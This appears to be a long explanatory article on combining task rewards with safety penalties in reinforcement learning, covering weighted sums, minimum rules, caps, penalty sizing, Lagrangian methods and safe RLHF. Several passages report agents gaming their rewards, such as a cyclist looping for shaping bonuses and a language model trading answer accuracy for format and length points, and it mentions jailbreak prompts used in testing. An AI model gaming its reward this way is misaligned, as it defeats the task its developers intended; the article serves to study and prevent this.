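# Combining task rewards and safety penalties in reinforcement learning: weighted sums, minimum rules and caps

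## Task rewards, safety terms and the ways to combine them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Engineers use it to train robots, simulated cars and the language models behind chatbots. The agent learns from one number at a time, so a designer who wants it both to do its job and to avoid harm has to combine a score for each goal into a single number. Different ways of combining the same two scores can produce quite different behaviour.

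A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a room to a door on the far side without hitting the people in between. At each moment the robot is in some state (its position and speed, and where the people are) and picks an action, such as turning left or rolling forward. Its policy is the rule it uses to pick actions, and training adjusts that policy. After each action the robot receives a reward. Researchers model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, and a reward for each such transition.

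Training aims at the return, the sum of the rewards over an episode (here, one crossing of the room). Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), shrinks each reward once for every step of delay:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose reaching the door gives a reward of 10, every other step gives 0, and γ is 0.9. A straight route that arrives on the fifth step has a return of 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.56. A detour that arrives on the eighth step has a return of 0.9⁷ × 10, or about 4.78. An optimal policy has the highest expected return from every state, so here it takes the straight route. The reward so far doesn't depend on whether a person is standing on that route, so the robot would take it either way.

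The task reward is what the agent receives for doing the task, and the safety term is whatever the designer adds to discourage harm. Researchers disagree about whether a single number can represent both. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) appeals to Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal. On that view, a designer who wants safety should write a better reward. The main alternative, the constrained formulation, keeps the safety cost separate and maximises the task return subject to a limit on that cost.

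### What a safety term can look like

The simplest safety term flags a bad event, such as a robot hitting someone, and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward. The flag can also end the episode or trigger a harsher consequence. In the framework of *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022), an agent that enters an unsafe state can never leave it, and every action it takes there gives a reward of −C, a constant penalty.

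A per-step penalty grows with the time spent in a risky state, instead of applying once per event. The robot might lose 0.1 for every step it spends within a metre of a person, so it loses more by lingering than by passing through.

A safety margin measures how far a state is from the safety limit, with positive values for safe states and negative values for unsafe ones. If the designer requires half a metre of clearance, a robot 0.8 metres from the nearest person has a margin of 0.3 metres, and a robot 0.4 metres away has a margin of −0.1 metres. Unlike a flag, a margin shows how close the robot is to a violation before one happens.

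Li, Vasile and Belta (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards*, wrote one task in three of these styles. A simulated arm with three joints had to reach a goal and keep away from two obstacles. The first reward used flags, giving 5 for being within 0.2 of the goal, −2 for touching an obstacle and 0 otherwise. The second used distances, subtracting a multiple of the distance to the goal and adding a multiple of the distances to the obstacles. It set no required clearance, so the arm kept earning more by moving away from an obstacle that was already far off. The third used margins, which were 0.2 minus the distance to the goal and, for each obstacle, the distance to it minus its radius. The reward came from the lowest of these margins, with additional rules for how to treat time.

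When the agent is a language model and the harm lies in what it writes, the safety term usually comes from another trained model, such as a classifier, rather than from a distance. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that labels text safe, controversial or unsafe, and a reward based on those labels. A response earns 1 if the guard model labels both the language model's reasoning and its final answer safe, and 0 if either is labelled controversial or unsafe.

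The other option is the score of a reward model, a network trained to rate responses on a scale. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its chat models, describes two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pair at OpenAI. The safety model there gives 1 to a response that complies fully with the content policy, 0 to a severe or definite violation, and a value in between to borderline cases. Unlike a yes-or-no verdict, a graded score can separate a slightly bad answer from a terrible one.

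### Reward shaping in the strict sense

People often call adding any such term "reward shaping". In reinforcement learning theory, the phrase has a narrower meaning, which matters for safety because it covers only additions that leave the best behaviour unchanged.

Shaping began as a way to speed up learning. A robot that gets no reward until it reaches the door may wander for a very long time first, so a designer may add rewards for progress along the way. The robot can then learn to collect these rewards without ever reaching the door. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give the example of a bicycle on a line of positions, where each ordinary move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If every move towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, a move forward gives 2 and a move back gives −1. Each back-and-forth loop therefore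 adds 1, and with no discounting the bicycle does better by looping for ever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes Randløv and Alstrøm, who reported in 1998 that their simulated cyclist, rewarded for heading towards the goal but not penalised for heading away, rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to avoid this. Give every state a number Φ (phi), its potential, chosen however the designer likes. Whenever the agent moves from one state to the next, add

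γΦ(next state) − Φ(state)

to the reward. An agent that climbs to a higher potential collects the difference, and an agent that slips back pays it again. With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along Klassen's line, a move forward earns −1 + 3 and a move back earns −1 − 3. The loop now costs 2 in total, exactly what it cost before anyone added a bonus.

The general proof is mostly a matter of watching terms cancel. Write s₀, s₁, s₂, s₃ for the states along a path of three steps and discount each step's addition in the usual way:

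- step 1 adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- step 2 adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
- step 3 adds γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the total is γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. On a path that never ends, the last term shrinks to zero with the powers of γ, as long as the potentials are bounded. The starting state doesn't depend on what the robot does next, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, and Klassen notes that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

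Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from changes of scale such as doubling the whole reward, a difference of potentials is the only addition that is sure to preserve the optimal policy unless one knows more about the environment. Other additions might be harmless in a particular room, but the designer has no guarantee. Misra, Langford and Artzi (2017), in *Mapping Instructions and Visual Observations to Actions with Reinforcement Learning*, give the extreme example of an added term equal to minus the original reward, which makes the sum always zero and every policy optimal.

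To discourage the delivery robot from passing close to people, its designer might set Φ to the distance from the nearest person, and to zero at the door. The robot would then lose reward as it approaches someone and regain it as it moves away. Over the whole crossing, the additions total −Φ(s₀) on both the straight route and the detour, so they don't change the straight route's lead of 6.56 to 4.78. Such a potential might help the robot learn faster, but it can't make the detour the better choice when the task reward favors the straight route.

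A safety term is usually meant to change the optimal policy. Suppose we replace the potential with a flat penalty of 3 for brushing past the person on the third step. After discounting, the penalty is 0.81 × 3 = 2.43, which lowers the straight route's return to 4.13 and makes the detour optimal. So "safety reward shaping", as people commonly use the phrase, is shaping only in the loose sense of editing the reward, and the invariance theorem does not cover it. The designer has to check that the optimal policy changes in the intended way.

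### Five rules for making one number out of two

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) calls any function that takes several reward scores and returns a single score an "aggregation rule". Five such rules cover most of the ways designers combine a task reward with a safety term.

A **weighted sum** sets the reward to task + w × safety, where w is a fixed weight. The safety term is a penalty if it is always zero or negative. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the fixed weighted sum as the common choice when language-model training uses several rewards.

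The **minimum rule** sets the reward to min(task, safety), the lower of the two scores. Li, Vasile and Belta derived it from logic, where "reach the goal *and* avoid the obstacles" is only as true as its weaker half. Li, Woo and colleagues call it the AND rule. If each score is either 0 or 1, the reward is 1 when both conditions hold and 0 otherwise.

With a **cap**, the reward is the task score unless a detector finds a violation, in which case it is min(c, task) for some constant c, usually a low one. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, for example, the task score comes from a helpfulness model, and the reward is min(−10, helpfulness) for an unsafe response, min(−5, helpfulness) for a refusal, and helpfulness otherwise.

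The **product** rule multiplies the task score by the safety score, with both normally between 0 and 1. Yuan and colleagues multiply helpfulness by safety, so a response with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. In *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025), a simulated car earns the percentage of the route it has just completed at each moment, multiplied by a factor below 1 for each softer rule it is breaking, such as the speed limit. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 from the reward. The range of the scores matters because two negative scores would multiply to a positive reward.

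A **gate** gives no credit for one score unless another, called the anchor, is satisfied. Li, Woo and colleagues write this as anchor × (1 + λ × other) / (1 + λ), where λ (lambda) sets how much the other score counts. If each score is either 0 or 1 and λ is 1, the reward is 0 when the anchor fails, 0.5 when only the anchor succeeds, and 1 when both succeed. They designed the formula for maths and programming problems, with correctness as the anchor and brevity or speed as the other score. A designer could also use safety as the anchor.

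The table below scores three crossings of the room under all five rules, applying each rule once to the whole crossing. The task and safety scores run from 0 to 1, and a detector reports a violation when safety falls below 0.5. The weight w is 1, the cap c is −1, and λ is 1. The gate's anchor is safety, counted as 0 if there is a violation and 1 otherwise. The numbers are invented for illustration.

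| What the robot does | Task | Safety | Weighted sum | Minimum | Cap | Product | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses fast, brushing past a person | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Takes the detour | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.80 |
| Stays where it started | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

All five rules rank the detour first. The weighted sum, the minimum and the product rank the near-collision above standing still, while the cap and the gate rank the near-collision last.

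These rankings depend largely on the settings. Lowering the weight in the sum to 0.5 puts the near-collision first, at 1.1 against 1.05 for the detour. Raising it to 2 puts standing still, at 2.0, above the near-collision, at 1.4. The minimum rule has no weight, but it depends on how the two scales are aligned. If the safety score were a signed margin and brushing past the person scored −0.3, the minimum would be −0.3 and the near-collision would rank below standing still. The gate depends on which score is the anchor. If arrival at the door is the anchor and the graded safety score is the extra, the near-collision earns 0.6 and standing still earns nothing.

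### Two different minimums

The minimum rule and the cap are easy to confuse because both use the operation "min" and people describe both as bounding the reward.

Under min(task, safety), both scores vary, and the safety score can limit the reward even when nothing has gone wrong. For example, if a crossing has a task score of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.6, which is above the detector's threshold, the reward is 0.6. A faster crossing with the same clearance still gets 0.6, and the robot can increase its reward only by giving people more room. The lower score is the binding term, the only one whose improvement raises the reward.

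Under min(constant, task), the safety measurement only determines whether the cap applies. The same crossing involves no violation, so the reward is the full 0.9, and extra clearance adds nothing. If the robot commits a violation, the reward drops to −1 whether the safety score is 0.4 or 0.1. The minimum rule would give rewards of 0.4 and 0.1 in those cases.

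## Adding a penalty and choosing its size

Nearly all the difficulty of using a weighted sum lies in choosing the weight. When the delivery robot's safety term is −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the weight is the size of the collision penalty, so choosing it means deciding how much collision risk to accept for a delivery.

### The penalty as a price of risk

Suppose a successful crossing is worth 10, a collision −50, and staying put 0. Let q be the probability that an attempted crossing ends in a collision, and ignore discounting. The expected return of an attempt is

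10(1 − q) − 50q = 10 − 60q

which is positive whenever q is below 1/6. A robot that hits someone on one crossing in seven therefore does better, by this reward, than a robot that stays where it is. A designer who would accept at most one collision in 1,000 crossings needs a penalty P for which 10 × 0.999 = P × 0.001, so P is 9,990. Few people would arrive at that figure by intuition.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) turned this calculation into a general test. The designer picks three outcomes: a failed gamble, a safe default and a successful gamble. The designer then finds the probability of success at which the gamble and the default have the same expected return, and compares it with the risk that people accept. For the robot above, that probability is 5/6.

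"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" surveys 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars, examines 10 of them closely and calculates returns for the 9 where this was possible. It first compares a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. The crash scored higher under 7 of the 9 reward functions. This can happen when a car collects reward along the way. If it earned 1 per metre and lost 5 for a crash, a car that crashed after ten metres would score 5, while a parked car would score 0.

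The indifference test was harder to pass. Knox and colleagues converted each indifference point into kilometres per collision and set it beside estimates for human drivers. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would still favour driving over parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply.)

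A very large penalty that would be right for a competent driver can teach an agent not to move early in training, when it is still bad at the task. With the penalty of 9,990, a robot that collides on half its crossings would average −4,990 per attempt, and it may settle on standing still before it has learned to steer. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

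In practice, designers mostly adjust the numbers by hand. Eight of the research teams described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had changed the weights or terms of the reward until the agent behaved acceptably. A weight found this way suits one algorithm and one training length, and it may have little to do with the level of risk anyone would defend.

### How large a penalty rules out avoidable harm

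A designer can use the indifference test to find how much risk a penalty permits. A stricter aim is to make the penalty so large that the optimal policy never enters an unsafe state it could have avoided. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma calculate the penalty size that achieves this when an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives −C at every step.

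The calculation has to allow for mistakes whose consequences come later. A robot rolling quickly towards someone may be unable to stop in time, even though it hasn't touched them yet. Thomas, Luo and Ma call such a state irrecoverable, meaning every sequence of actions from it ends in a violation. They assume the violation comes within H steps. For the robot, H is roughly the number of steps it needs to brake to a halt.

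Task rewards lie between r_min and r_max. We now compare the best outcome that could follow an unsafe action with the worst that could follow a safe one.

- After an unsafe action, the agent could at best collect r_max for H steps and then −C for ever. With discounting, this comes to [r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).
- After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever, and at worst it collects r_min at each step. This comes to r_min / (1 − γ).

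The safe action is sure to be better if the first amount is smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − γ) and rearranging gives

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max

With rewards between 0 and 1 and a γ of 0.99, C must exceed about 0.11 when H is 10, about 1.73 when H is 100, and about 151 when H is 500. The required penalty grows with H because the agent receives its reward now, while discounting shrinks a penalty that comes much later.

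The first two values look small only because the penalty applies at every step. A penalty of C at every step forever lowers the discounted return by C / (1 − γ), which is 100C here, so the totals are about 11 and 173. The maximum return from the task is 100. A designer who ends the episode at a violation and applies the penalty only once has to use the totals.

The result assumes that each action leads to one definite next state. If chance is involved, there may be no action that is entirely safe. The designer must list the states that count as violations but need not list the irrecoverable ones. The result also requires knowledge of how the world responds to actions, and it describes the optimal policy, which a real agent only approximates.

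To get round the last problem, Thomas, Luo and Ma train several neural networks to predict the next state, simulate up to 10 steps ahead from states the agent has visited, and recalculate C from the lowest and highest rewards seen so far. They tested this on four simulated robots. A violation meant falling over or, for the cheetah-like one, touching the ground with its head. They report far fewer violations than several methods that learn without a predictive model, with comparable task performance. In theory, the agent should plan against the worst of the networks' predictions, but the experiments used the average, which worked better, so the guarantee doesn't fully apply to the trained robots.

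### Letting the agent estimate the penalty

Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for a penalty that also works when actions have uncertain results. They consider tasks without discounting in which every episode ends at a goal or in an unsafe state. In their simplest example, each move gives a reward of −1, and the unsafe state is nearer than the goal. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than 1, the optimal policy goes straight there, because that ends the episode soonest. A penalty above 2 makes the goal the better choice.

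Their general answer, the "Minmax penalty", depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter, D, is the longest time an episode can be expected to last, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish. Controllability, written K here, measures how much a change of policy alters the chance of a safe ending. For any two policies, find the state from which their chances differ most; K is the smallest such difference over all pairs. In their example it is 1 when actions have certain results and falls to 0 when the outcome is pure chance. The reward for entering an unsafe state should then be just below

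min(R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D / K)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest task rewards. Over a whole episode, no policy can gain more than about (R_max − R_min) × D in task reward by taking a dangerous route, so the penalty has to outweigh that. If a change of policy shifts the chance of harm by only half, the penalty must be twice as large to have the same effect. With rewards from −0.1 to 1 and a D of 20, the formula gives −22 when K is 1 and −44 when K is 0.5.

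Nangue Tasse and colleagues also claim that any lighter penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe, which is too strong as stated. For example, suppose a robot is one step from a safe exit worth 1 and one step from an unsafe exit worth −0.5, with task rewards between 0 and 1. The formula gives a penalty of 1, yet the optimal policy already takes the safe exit at −0.5. The definition of K is also awkward, because it gives 0 whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state. The formula is more useful for showing what raises the penalty than for calculating it exactly.

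Most learning algorithms already estimate the value of each state, meaning the return the agent can expect from there. The agent can use these estimates to set the penalty without estimating K separately. It keeps track of the lowest and highest values and rewards it has met, and sets the penalty to the lowest value minus the highest value, or to the lowest reward if that is lower. If its value estimates run from −3 to 9, entering an unsafe state gives −12. When accidents happen by chance, they reduce the lowest value, and the penalty grows.

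Nangue Tasse and colleagues began their experiments on a small grid, where the agent had to reach a goal worth 1 without stepping into lava. Each step subtracted 0.1 from the reward, and a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They compared fixed penalties between 0 and 5, averaging results over 70 runs of 10,000 episodes. Small penalties produced unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning, while the estimated penalty balanced safety and learning speed well. When they made the agent's actions less reliable, the estimated penalty rose.

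In a harder test, a simulated robot had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, and any collision ended the episode. Over 10 runs, the estimated penalty led to a much lower failure rate than a standard algorithm or two constrained methods with a cost limit of 0. The robot also earned less task reward, partly because it was rewarded for moving towards the goal and the safe routes were longer.

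The method requires that a collision end the episode. In a version of the task where the robot could carry on after a collision, the method still had fewer violations during training than the other methods, but struggled to collect reward while avoiding the hazards. It also treats all harm as equally bad, so breaking a vase gets the same penalty as hitting a child. A follow-up, *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL* (Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues, 2026), reduces the rule to the gap between the highest and lowest estimated values, so the designer has no new setting to tune.

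### When tuning the penalty does not help

All of this assumes that some penalty size between those that make the agent reckless and those that make it motionless gives good behaviour, and that training will find that behaviour, but sometimes neither assumption holds.

SafeLife is a set of grid puzzles based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells survive, spread or die by fixed rules. The agent should complete a task on the grid without disturbing unrelated patterns. *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning*, from Weights & Biases, which makes tools for tracking machine-learning experiments, reports what happened on three tasks as the penalty for disturbing those patterns varied.

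When the task was to remove patterns, small penalties barely changed performance or safety. Performance fell quickly once the penalty weight passed about 0.35. At slightly higher weights, the side effects almost vanished because the agent had stopped doing the task. Weights between these two points gave both poor performance and poor safety.

When the task was to create patterns, some agents earned fairly high rewards and others caused few side effects, but none managed both. On a combined score that subtracted heavily for side effects, every trained agent did worse than one that took no actions at all. In the navigation task, the agent could cross either a fragile region or a robust one that soon recovered from any disturbance. Larger penalties reduced the damage somewhat, but no penalty reliably taught the agent to take the robust route. It had not learned to tell the two kinds of pattern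 apart, and a larger penalty does not supply that knowledge. (There are also compromises that no weighted sum can select, however well the agent learns.)

*Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) compared a penalty with a different kind of protection. In two tasks the agent steered a ball towards a moving target, and in two others it flew a spaceship between walls. Touching the boundary ended the episode. One set of agents received a penalty for coming close to the boundary. The penalty was −1 in the ball tasks, where the highest reward per step was 1, and −1,000 in the spaceship tasks, where reaching the target earned 1,000.

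Other agents had a safety layer, a small calculation between the policy and the motors. Before training, Dalal and colleagues recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and fitted a model of how an action changes the distance to each boundary one step later. If the model predicted that an action would bring the agent too close to a boundary, the layer replaced it with the nearest action that would not.

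Agents with the safety layer never crossed a boundary in any of the 10 runs on any task, and they learned faster. When agents were trained with the penalty instead, a significant share of episodes ended in violations at every setting. In the spaceship tasks the penalty made results worse, and the agents ended up with highly negative returns. An agent that learns from a penalty has to commit violations before it can learn to avoid them, and in these tasks each violation also ended its search for the target early.

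The comparison was not quite even. Dalal and colleagues tried starting the penalty at six distances from the boundary but did not vary its size, so their results don't rule out that a different size would have worked. The count of zero violations also excludes the earlier random episodes, which could end at a boundary.

These early results come from small simulated worlds, but later work supports filtering actions. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested safety filters on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks with hazards and speed limits. It reports no violations during training and final performance as good as or better than that of unfiltered agents. A filter only works if dangerous actions can be identified before the agent takes them. Agents that have to learn which actions are dangerous from the penalty or cost signal alone still violate the rules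 on the harder tasks in the same benchmark.

### Setting a limit and letting the weight adjust

Choosing a penalty of 9,990 is an indirect way of saying "at most one collision in 1,000 crossings". The constrained formulation lets the designer say it directly:

maximise the expected task return, subject to expected cost ≤ d

Here the cost might be 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, which makes d the acceptable collision rate. The usual way to solve this problem is to turn it back into a weighted sum with a weight that moves. The agent maximises

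task return − λ(cost − d)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the current price of a unit of cost. After each round of training, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates the price:

new λ = max(0, λ + step size × (cost − d))

If the robot collides on 20 crossings in 1,000 when the limit is 1 in 1,000, λ rises and each collision carries a larger penalty. λ falls if the robot stops colliding altogether, so the robot can then hurry a little. The designer no longer has to guess a weight, although the starting value of λ and the size of its steps still matter. Because λ is adjusted in response to past collisions, it can overshoot, and the robot may alternate between being too cautious and too reckless. Some versions add terms to the update to damp these swings.

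The best-known use of this idea in language models is Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce responses that people prefer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) describes Safe RLHF as using a reward model to score how helpful a response is and a separate cost model to score how harmful it is. Training raises average helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, and λ changes during training. A further penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting version.

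### The case for going back to a fixed penalty

Pandit and colleagues argue that the moving weight causes trouble of its own. It makes training unstable, and its theoretical guarantee covers the average over all the policies that training passes through, while a developer releases only one of them. (Lagrangian training can also collapse under GRPO, an algorithm that scores each response against others to the same prompt.) They propose a fixed weight, with a penalty that applies only above the limit:

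maximise helpfulness − λ × max(harm − d, 0)

Harm below the limit carries no penalty, so reducing it further does not raise the score. Under the Lagrangian formula, however, any reduction in harm raises the score as long as λ is above zero.

A large enough fixed weight λ keeps the violation small. Suppose helpfulness scores lie between 0 and R_max. A policy that exceeds the limit by more than ε (epsilon) loses more than λε to the penalty and gains at most R_max in helpfulness. If λ is at least R_max / ε, the loss is greater than the gain. Pandit and colleagues state this bound for scores between −R_max and R_max, but a policy could gain up to 2R_max over that range, so the same argument requires twice the weight.

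With an R_max of 10 and an ε of 0.001, λ would be 10,000, almost the same as the crash penalty of 9,990 from the indifference test. The two are close because both calculations find the penalty that outweighs a gain of 10 when the chance of harm is one in a thousand.

The guarantee covers only the average harm over all prompts and responses, as Pandit and colleagues acknowledge, so a model could satisfy it and still give some dangerous answers. They tried several weights and chose one that balanced safety and helpfulness, rather than using the weight in the theorem. This brings back some of the hand-tuning that a guarantee might have removed.

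People compared the resulting model's responses with Safe RLHF's on 1,172 prompts. On harmlessness, the new model won 677 comparisons, lost 455 and tied 40. On helpfulness, it won 602, lost 503 and tied 67. Its lead on harmlessness was much narrower against two other safety-training methods, with win rates of about 52% and 51%. Pandit and colleagues also tried 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. Their own cost model rated 106 of the new model's responses safe, compared with 22 of Safe RLHF's.

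Pandit and colleagues also replaced the cost model, so it is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the fixed penalty. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from comparisons between pairs of responses. Five responses to a prompt give ten comparisons but only five labels of safe or unsafe, so training the model to rank responses can lead it to score a harmless one as unsafe. In one of their examples, it rated advice to call a locksmith unsafe. It marked 94 of 1,000 responses by the Safe RLHF model as safe. The replacement, trained only on safe and unsafe labels, marked 786 as safe, and human reviewers agreed on 714 of those. The better cost model could account for much of the improvement, however the weight was set.

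### When the limit is zero

For some harms, the only acceptable rate is zero. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) point out in *SB-TRPO* that with a zero limit, the Lagrange multiplier λ can rise but never fall, because cost can't be negative and so never drops below the limit. The agent may stay unsafe for a long time if λ starts low, and it remains overcautious for the rest of training if λ climbs too high.

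Another approach, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), searches near the current policy for the best one that meets the limit. If no nearby policy meets it, CPO ignores the task and reduces cost as fast as it can. When the limit is zero, CPO can spend much of its time doing this and often ends up with a policy that is fairly safe but bad at the task.

At each update, SB-TRPO works out the largest reduction in cost available near the current policy, requires only a fixed fraction of it, and uses the remaining freedom to improve the task reward. Wagner and colleagues set the fraction at 0.75 throughout. They prove that, in an environment with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version approaches the lowest possible cost and the best task return available at that cost. The designer still has to choose the fraction, since higher fractions gave safer agents and lower fractions gave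 more reward.

They compared it with ten other methods on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of zero and five runs each. The table shows four of the tasks. Each cell gives the average task return, counting any episode with a violation as 0, followed by the share of episodes without a violation. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian add a Lagrange multiplier to PPO and TRPO, two standard training algorithms.

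| Task | SB-TRPO | PPO-Lagrangian | TRPO-Lagrangian | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Circle | 7.5; 99% | 7.5; 86% | 11; 81% | 0.96; 99% |
| Point Goal | 1.6; 68% | 1.3; 47% | 0.09; 79% | −1.3; 86% |
| Car Goal | 1.4; 66% | 1.2; 45% | 0.23; 75% | −0.73; 82% |
| Hopper Velocity | 860; 100% | 510; 58% | 72; 60% | 880; 100% |

In the two Goal tasks, a robot has to reach a target among many hazards. CPO was the safest of the four methods, but its returns were negative. SB-TRPO did the task better but still broke the rules in about a third of episodes. When Wagner and colleagues raised the cost limit from 0 to 15 for the other methods, those methods became much less safe on the easier tasks with little gain in reward. On the harder tasks, their rewards rose modestly, but they became clearly less safe.

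Other recent methods also change how training moves towards the limit. *SafeMPO* (Mattick, Seuß and Mutschler, 2026) improves safety in small steps instead of forcing the policy to meet every constraint at once. *CSPO* (2026) reports that its method recovers from violations faster, and earns higher returns within the constraints, than leading Lagrangian and penalty methods. On the harder Safety Gymnasium tasks, though, none of the methods that Wagner and colleagues tested came close to perfect safety. They attribute this partly to noisy cost estimates and to violations being too rare to learn from easily, and they recommend adding safeguards that operate while the agent is in use.

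## Taking the lower of the task reward and the safety reward

A weight sets an exchange rate between the task score and the safety score, whether a designer fixes it or an algorithm adjusts it. If the delivery robot's reward is task + w × safety, a gain of w in the task score offsets the loss of one unit of safety. Under the minimum rule, which has no such rate, a crossing with a safety score of 0.2 earns at most 0.2, however quickly the parcel arrives.

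*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of this kind of compensation. A language model learning to solve maths problems received three equally weighted scores, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The other two scores gained about 0.70 combined, four times what accuracy lost. Wrong answers with the right format and length soon dominated, because each earned 2 points out of 3, whereas the minimum rule would have given each 0.

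The rule therefore suits a designer who needs both scores to be acceptable, but it doesn't put safety first. A reckless robot with a task score of 1.0 and a safety score of 0.1 gets the same reward as an idle robot with the scores reversed. A designer who thinks a collision is worse than an undelivered parcel has to build that into the safety score, for instance by making it negative after a collision.

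### A compromise that no weighted sum selects

Suppose training could produce three policies for the robot. The fast policy scores 1.0 for the task and 0.1 for safety, the balanced policy scores 0.5 for both, and the timid policy scores 0.1 for the task and 1.0 for safety. Many designers would want the balanced one.

To cover every weighted sum at once, let the weight on the task be p and the weight on safety be 1 − p. (Any two positive weights can be scaled to add up to 1 without changing which policy wins.) The scores are then:

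- fast: p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.9p
- balanced: 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5
- timid: 0.1p + (1 − p) = 1 − 0.9p

The weighted scores of the fast and timid policies always add up to 1.1, so the higher of them is at least 0.55 and the balanced policy never scores highest. As the designer raises p past one half, the best policy switches directly from timid to fast. The minimum rule gives the fast and timid policies 0.1 each and the balanced policy 0.5, so it selects the balanced policy.

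On a graph with the task score along one axis and the safety score along the other, the balanced policy lies slightly below the straight line between the other two. Choosing by weighted sum is like sliding a ruler across the graph from the bottom left, at an angle set by the weights, and picking the last point it touches. The ruler always touches at least one of the other two policies after the balanced one, so no choice of weights selects the balanced policy. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) make the same point in *Scalar reward is not enough* about concave regions, or dents, in the Pareto front, the set of policies where improving one score means worsening another.

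A weighted sum does not select the middle policy because that policy lies below the line between the other two. If it scored 0.6 on both rewards, it would be just as balanced but would lie above the line, and a weighted sum would select it for any p between about 0.44 and 0.56.

### Before or after averaging

The balanced policy looks less attractive once the robot can choose at random. Suppose it flips a coin before each crossing, then follows the fast policy on heads and the timid policy on tails. Its task and safety scores both average 0.55, higher than the balanced policy's. Whether the coin flip wins under the minimum rule depends on whether we average the scores before or after taking the minimum.

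| Policy | Average task | Average safety | Minimum of the averages | Average of the minimums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Balanced | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Timid | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Coin flip | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

Every crossing under the coin flip is either fast or timid, and in both cases the lower of the two rewards is 0.1. If we average each reward over the crossings before taking the minimum, these two poor outcomes look like one good compromise.

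Researchers who work with several rewards have names for the two orders. If u is the rule that combines the scores and E is the average over outcomes, *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines them as:

- scalarised expected returns: u(E[returns])
- expected scalarised returns: E[u(returns)]

With a weighted sum, combining the rewards and then averaging gives the same result as averaging each reward and then combining them, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. For other rules, *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that the two orders can lead to very different policies.

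The order of averaging also matters for rules other than the minimum. *AETDICE* (2026) works through a similar choice between two extreme actions and a middle one, using a rule that ranks outcomes by the product of their two returns. The product is 9 for each extreme and 16 for the middle action. A coin flip between the extremes scores 25 if we average the returns before multiplying them, but 9 if we multiply first. Averaging first therefore picks the coin flip, while multiplying first picks the middle action. A weighted sum picks an extreme.

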